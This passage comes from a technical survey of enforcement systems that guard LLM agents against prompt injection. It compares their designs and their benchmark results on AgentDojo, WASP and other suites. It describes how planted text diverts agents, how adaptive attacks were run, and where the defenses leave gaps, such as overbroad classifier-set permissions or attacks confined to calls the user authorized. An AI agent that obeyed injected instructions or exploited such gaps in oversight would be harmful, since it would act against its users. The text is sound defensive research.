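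Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded coding runs, 114 of which broke a rule. Some violations came directly from a tool call, while others happened inside a script or a harmless-looking file. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three defenses that examined tool calls, including FIDES, detected 34–40% and handled almost none of the violations inside harmless-looking files correctly. The test deliberately included many indirect violations, so the gap might be smaller in ordinary work. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs, nearly always because the language model that translated the rules made them too broad.

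ActPlane tells the agent which rule it broke and how to comply, whereas ordinary sandboxes often return only a generic error. With this explanation, agents corrected their behavior after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% without it.

Zheng and colleagues trust ActPlane's code inside the operating system and the rules loaded before the agent starts. They leave the rule compiler out of the trusted computing base, arguing that its bugs can weaken only rules the agent writes for itself. But the same compiler appears to translate the trusted rules, so a bug in it could weaken those too.

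### Arbiter-K's graph of instructions

Some systems monitor the model's steps instead of the operating system's. *From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbiter-K, which turns each step into a typed instruction, such as generating text, loading data, calling a tool or verifying a result. A graph records which instructions used the results of others.

Data from outside sources, private local data and everything the model generates start out tainted, and taint spreads along the graph. Tainted data can't reach a sensitive tool until a `VERIFY` instruction clears it through human approval or a deterministic check. `VERIFY` is a form of endorsement, so the protection depends on how reliable that approval or check is. Because all model output is tainted, even an email that Ana requested needs verification.

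Arbiter-K analyzes the text of shell commands but doesn't trace what they do. Its parser assigned a type and a risk level to all 36 shell commands in the test cases, but those 36 included only 13 different commands. The parser also can't determine from `python make_report.py` which files the script will open.

Wen and colleagues replayed 1,914 unsafe operations from earlier successful attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Adding Arbiter-K raised the share blocked from 6.17% to 92.95%. It also lowered the share of safe operations allowed from 92.95% to 88.78%, mainly by blocking some calendar changes, messages to outsiders and work handed to other sessions. But Arbiter-K's rules for single operations, used without its other policies, blocked 93.0% of the unsafe operations, so the test shows that stricter rules help but provides little evidence that the graph does.

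### AgentKernel's bridge, and the classifiers it trusts

AgentKernel combines checks on tool calls with enforcement in the operating system. The agent is supposed to reach models, tools and storage only through three controlled interfaces. A tool call then passes through four layers:

1. Fixed rules compare the call with the agent's permissions and the access that the tool declares it needs.
2. If the rules can't settle the matter, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's goal. It may ask a person to confirm.
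3. The kernel lists the files and network addresses the tool may use, and installs this list in the operating system before the tool starts. The list also applies to any process the tool starts, and the system pauses a process that violates it.
4. Afterwards, the kernel compares what happened with the agent's plan. This can reveal actions that the agent claimed to have taken but didn't.

If the list for Ana's script includes the notes but not the budget, the script can't open the budget, whatever its code does. But if the script needs both the budget and a connection to a server, the list has to permit both, and the description of the third layer includes no mechanism for tracking whether the script sends the budget's contents over that connection. Tether and ActPlane do track such flows. AgentKernel is still a design, and Zou and colleagues leave tests of its speed and security to later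 work.

Zou and colleagues give two different accounts of the trusted computing base. The first lists the registry that issues agent identities, the local kernel, the three interfaces, eBPF and the cryptography. The discussion of limitations adds two language-model classifiers, one that screens incoming content and one that judges calls in the second layer. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how well these classifiers resist attack and that a failure in one could affect other parts of the system. The classifiers also conflict with Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify.

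A classifier that could only add denials would weaken the guarantee less, because the fixed rules would still limit every call it wrongly let through. In AgentKernel, however, the first two layers together determine the list that the operating system enforces, so if the classifier wrongly accepts a call, the enforced list may be too broad. The agent's signed permissions and the tool's declared needs still set an outer limit. Zou and colleagues suggest removing the second-layer classifier if fixed rules and eBPF prove expressive enough without it.

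## Measured protection and its cost

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and attacks in simulated applications, to test whether the code applies label checks correctly and how much useful work the agent can still do. A proof about the checks can't establish either. Benchmarks have to measure both security and usefulness, because an agent that made no calls would stop every attack but do little useful work.

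### AgentDojo and the FIDES baseline

AgentDojo has four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and 36 injection tasks, which are things an attacker wants the agent to do. To stage an attack, the benchmark plants text in data that the agent will read during a user task. Simple programs then check whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's. This gives two measures:

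- **Task completion rate:** the share of user tasks in which the agent achieves the user's goal.
- **Attack success rate:** the share of attacks in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Costa and colleagues ran every user task with every injection task from the same environment, using GPT-4o as the model. The planted text came from a fixed template that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. They then reviewed the successful attacks by hand:

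| Agent | Successes counted by AgentDojo | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 160 | 152 |
| Basic agent that first discards tools it doesn't need | 25 | 20 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 23 | 21 |
| Agent that can never inspect hidden data, no policy checks | 12 | 0 |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 20 | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 3 | 0 |

Hiding untrusted data in variables stopped most attacks by itself, but only the policy checks stopped all of them. The checks also stopped every attack on the basic agent, so the case for using FIDES instead depends on how many tasks it completes.

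The zeros also depend on the review. In some of the cases that Costa and colleagues reclassified, AgentDojo had counted an attack as successful although the kernel had blocked the call. In others, planted text had an effect that the policy allowed, such as a Slack message with no link that revealed nothing confidential. In a third group, the attack changed only the wording of some text. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policy, although some attacks did affect the agent.

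Costa and colleagues' claim that almost all attacks succeeded against the basic agent seems too strong. *PACE* counts 629 pairs of user task and injection task in the version of AgentDojo it used, and 152 would be about a quarter of those.

The checks were expensive. With no attack under way, the agents completed these shares of the user tasks:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
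| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average across the four environments, FIDES with checks completed 50% of tasks, 8 percentage points more than the basic agent with checks. The unprotected agent completed 84%, 34 points more than FIDES with checks. More than half of that gap remains when FIDES runs without checks, so that part comes from GPT-4o's difficulty working with hidden variables. For example, the model sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls.

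Travel is the one environment where FIDES did worse than the basic agent with checks. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks, so the checks didn't hurt the basic agent there, while FIDES still had to handle variables. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%, and its average lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points.

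Some tasks fail because the policy works as designed. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks require the agent to read data before it can choose its next call. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the policy blocks the payment once the agent has read the file.

### Labels drawn from the attacks

AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They inferred confidentiality labels from the tasks, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. They labeled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's injection tasks plants text in it, so if any attack uses the body of an email, the bodies of all emails are untrusted.

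This gives a clear baseline, but it means every attack arrived through a field the kernel already treated as untrusted. The experiment therefore tested the system with correct labels and couldn't measure how often an administrator would overlook a source that an attacker can write to.

The effect on task completion is mixed. Distrusting every email body is stricter than necessary, since some senders can be authenticated. But every field that no attack used stayed trusted, which allowed some tasks to be completed. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious from its amount alone, without opening the untrusted description, and changed the password. The policy permitted this because amounts were trusted. But whoever makes a payment chooses its amount, so an attacker could have triggered the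 change.

The instructions that explain variables to the model could also have favored workspace tasks. Costa and colleagues tuned them on those tasks, and FIDES with checks had its best result there.

### Counting interventions

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these are unfair to label checks. The protected agent fails a task as soon as the kernel blocks a necessary call, while the unprotected agent runs every call without approval. In practice, many agents ask a person to approve any consequential call, so the useful comparison is how often each agent has to ask.

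For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of calls that fail the policy and therefore need a person's approval. Kolluri and colleagues define two measures:

- intervention load = the sum of v(τ) over all tasks that the agent completed
- TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / (number of all tasks)

TCR@0 is the agent's task completion rate with no help, and TCR@∞ is its rate with unlimited help. For an agent that asks before every consequential call, v(τ) counts all of those calls.

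On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that always asked had a load of 48.2. Adding label checks, so that the agent asked only when a call failed the policy, lowered the load to 32.4 with no change in the tasks completed. PRUDENTIA, which tells the model about labels and policies so that it can plan around them, compared with FIDES as follows:

| Model | FIDES load | PRUDENTIA load | FIDES TCR@0 | PRUDENTIA TCR@0 |
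|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

The paper's headline claim is that PRUDENTIA needs up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES, a figure that comes from the o4-mini results. With GPT-5 it needed more than five times fewer, but with GPT-4o it did worse than FIDES on both measures. Planning around a policy evidently requires a model that reasons well.

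Label checks also reduce task completion less with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks without help, about the same as the 72.3% that the basic agent completed with unlimited approvals. The large losses in the GPT-4o results are therefore a poor guide to how label checks affect task completion with stronger models.

The intervention load leaves out failed tasks, so an agent that gave up on everything difficult would have a very low load. In most failed runs, Kolluri and colleagues saw the agent repeatedly attempt calls that the policy didn't allow, and a real user would have had to answer those requests until she stopped the run. TCR@k is the better measure because it counts failed tasks in the denominator. Both measures assume that people approve the right calls.

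### WASP, where the agent can ignore what it reads

WASP tests agents that operate a web browser on simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, while an attacker plants text on the page to divert the agent. Each of the 21 attacker goals comes in two forms and is paired with both user tasks, which makes 84 cases.

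Kolluri and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent at all, even if the agent never reached the attacker's goal. Across four models and the two sites, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15–61% of cases. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no interventions and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every setting.

These tasks suit the design unusually well because an agent can upvote a post without reading it. PRUDENTIA could therefore keep all text written by other users in hidden variables and still finish the tasks. Kolluri and colleagues expected FIDES to do about as well for the same reason. The result confirms that hiding works when the agent can choose its actions without the hidden text, but it provides no evidence about text the agent has to act on, such as to-do lists or support tickets.

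### Tokens, turns and time

Protection also requires more computation. With GPT-4o, an average AgentDojo banking task cost about 0.4 cents for the basic agent with label checks, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for PRUDENTIA. The extra cost comes from longer instructions, calls to the isolated model and planning steps. With o4-mini, the average number of turns in a banking task rose from 2.6 for the basic agent to 3.4 for FIDES and 7.9 for PRUDENTIA. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs, and most of the input tokens were cached, which makes them cheaper and faster to process.

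The researchers who tested PRUDENTIA did not record elapsed time, but they suggest the number of turns as a rough substitute. The software that tested PACE recorded the delay for each run, but the PACE paper reports no overall figure. Comparing two labels takes much less computation than a model call, so most of the delay in a system like PRUDENTIA probably comes from the extra turns. PACE also searches a graph and verifies certificates before each call, and the delay from those steps would need to be measured separately.

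### APPA's tests of longer work

AgentDojo tasks usually end soon after the agent reads something, so they rarely show whether a restricted context interferes with later work. Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on two other benchmarks. AgentThreatBench is a public set of 24 tasks based on a list of agent risks from OWASP, a software security organization. Bench-Corp is their own set of 20 office scenarios, including the earlier legal packet and onboarding buddy examples. Programs scored both benchmarks by checking what the agent had changed or sent.

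The experiments covered 6,600 runs with three models. In half of them, an added instruction encouraged the model to follow commands it found in data, so that the attacks would test the kernel even if the model would normally resist them. APPA's full policy was active in 1,320 runs:

| Benchmark | Runs with APPA's policy | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with APPA | Tasks completed without protection |
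|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 720 | 0 | 64.2–76.7% | 83.3–97.5% |
| Bench-Corp | 600 | 0 | 87–91% | 88–93% |

The ranges cover the different models and instructions. On Bench-Corp, attacks succeeded in 30–38% of runs when the same agent ran without enforcement, under a permissive policy.

APPA barely lowered task scores on Bench-Corp but lowered them considerably more on AgentThreatBench. One reason is that Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's own mechanisms, such as one-time releases and rulings. On AgentThreatBench, many failures came from tasks about poisoned memory, where APPA lets an isolated branch return only an answer in a fixed form. In three of those tasks, the answer was usually correct but lacked the exact phrase that the scoring program required, so part of the measured drop is an artifact of scoring.

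A smaller experiment on Bench-Corp measured what the exceptions contribute. With GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the full system completed 88% of tasks. Completion fell to 56.5% when the agent couldn't create branches and to 35% when the kernel didn't offer it remedies after a denial. The exceptions more than doubled the completion rate on these tasks, and no attack succeeded in any version.

### PACE on eight benchmarks

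*PACE* has the widest coverage of the four evaluations, with eight benchmarks and three models. It compares systems on 79 combinations of model and attack type. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of them, tied for the lowest in 14 and did worse than some other defense in three. On AgentDojo, the results for the most successful type of attack were:

| Model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, PACE | Completion, unprotected | Completion, PACE |
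|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

These figures describe PACE-P, the more lenient version, which can restore calls that the path check has blocked. Attacks still succeeded at a noticeable rate with two of the models. Task completion never fell by more than three percentage points across the full benchmarks, a far smaller loss than in the early FIDES results.

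PACE reduced task completion much more in a second experiment, which tested every combination of its three main parts on 1,167 selected cases with the Qwen model to see what each part contributed. On the cases from AgentDyn, one of the other benchmarks, PACE halved task completion, from 66.7% to 33.3%. On the full AgentDyn benchmark, the same model lost only about three percentage points. *PACE* notes that the selected cases have a different mix of tasks, so the loss evidently depends heavily on what people ask the agent to do.

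The AgentDojo cases in this experiment also bear on the division between influence and authority:

| Version of PACE | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Only the check on paths from untrusted or protected data | 0% | 13.6% |
| Only the check against capabilities from the user's request | 0% | 64.6% |
| Complete system | 0% | 67.2% |

Tracking influence alone stopped the attacks by blocking most of the work. The capability check, which tests whether the user authorized a call, also stopped them but left most of the work intact. This supports the use of grants, but only against attacks that try to trigger calls the user's request doesn't cover. The experiment couldn't show that the complete system was more secure than the capability check alone, because no attacks succeeded against either.

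### Results that disagree

AgentDojo can measure a defense only if some attacks succeed without it. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, models resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even without policy enforcement, so the test couldn't distinguish between defenses. The paper also mentions stronger, automated attacks, which may succeed against a model that resists fixed text. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their main evaluation for a similar reason. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the planted instructions in 160 unprotected workspace runs, or in another 60 runs with five kinds of attack, whereas GPT-4o had followed 31%.

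*PACE* reports the opposite for the same model and benchmark, with attacks succeeding in 99–100% of unprotected runs. Kravchenko and colleagues' use of only the workspace for their 160 runs can't explain the difference. The workspace accounts for 240 of the 629 pairs in *PACE*, so if no attack had succeeded there, the overall rate could not have exceeded about 62%. The two groups must have differed in something else, such as their instructions to the model, its settings, the attack text or the scoring. Until the cause is known, neither unprotected rate is a reliable estimate of how vulnerable the model is.

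Results for FIDES also disagree. Kolluri and colleagues expected it to perform much like PRUDENTIA on WASP, where no attack succeeded against PRUDENTIA. In *PACE*'s tests of FIDES on WASP, one type of attack succeeded in 24–40% of cases, and with Qwen the agent completed no tasks. Kravchenko and colleagues tested two configurations of FIDES on Bench-Corp. These completed 36–46% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26–35% of runs.

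In each of these tests, the developers of a competing system adapted FIDES to a new benchmark, so the tests don't independently replicate the original FIDES results. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that their FIDES policies didn't include Bench-Corp's rules about exact recipients, the order of actions or one-time releases. Attacks that broke only those rules could succeed without violating the policy FIDES enforced. The comparison therefore reveals more about the policies than about the kernels.

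### Attacks that respond to the defense

A fixed attack template is a weak test because a real attacker can see an attack fail and try another. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which such adaptive attacks defeated a combination of two training-based defenses every time and bypassed 12 others about as easily. All of these defenses relied on a model to recognize or resist malicious text. A kernel with fixed rules doesn't have this weakness, but an attacker may still find a gap in its labels, policies or tracing of arguments.

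*PACE* includes a small adaptive test on AgentDojo. A language model wrote new versions of the planted text, four at a time, after seeing earlier attempts, the agent's calls and the kernel's decisions. This search had up to 50 runs for each of 30 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. It succeeded on 21 pairs against the unprotected agent and on none against PACE. PACE blocked all 157 of the attacker's target calls that reached it.

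The choice of pairs limits what this result means. Before the search, the researchers checked whether the user's request authorized the attacker's intended calls in each of the 629 pairs. In 375 pairs it did not, and the researchers drew the 30 test pairs from these, excluding banking. In the other 254 pairs, the calls passed the authorization check, although another of PACE's checks might still have stopped them. An adaptive attacker would do better to concentrate on those pairs, for example by changing the details of a payment the user had requested. The test also used only one model, as both attacker and target.

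### Zero observed attacks

A run of failed attacks puts an upper limit on the success rate, but the limit depends on how many of the attempts were independent. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n.

For APPA's 1,320 runs, this gives a limit of about 0.2%. But those runs repeat only 44 task designs with different models, instructions and random variation. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that repetitions are not independent tasks. If each design counts once, the limit is about 7%. For the adaptive test of PACE, with 30 pairs, the paper's own interval has an upper limit of 11.4%.

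Even these limits apply only to attacks drawn from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker doesn't choose attacks at random and can keep reusing one that works. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore say that the absence of successful attacks in their tests doesn't prove attacks impossible.

A claim that no attack is possible has to come from the design. In FIDES, a call that violates the policy can't run, whatever the planted text contains, provided that the labels are correct and every call passes through the check. That argument doesn't depend on a benchmark, and the 152 blocked attacks add little to it. The benchmark can test whether the program meets those conditions, but here the labels were correct by construction. PACE-P has no comparable proof that untrusted data cannot influence a restored call, so the case for the safety of those calls depends more on the measured attack rates.
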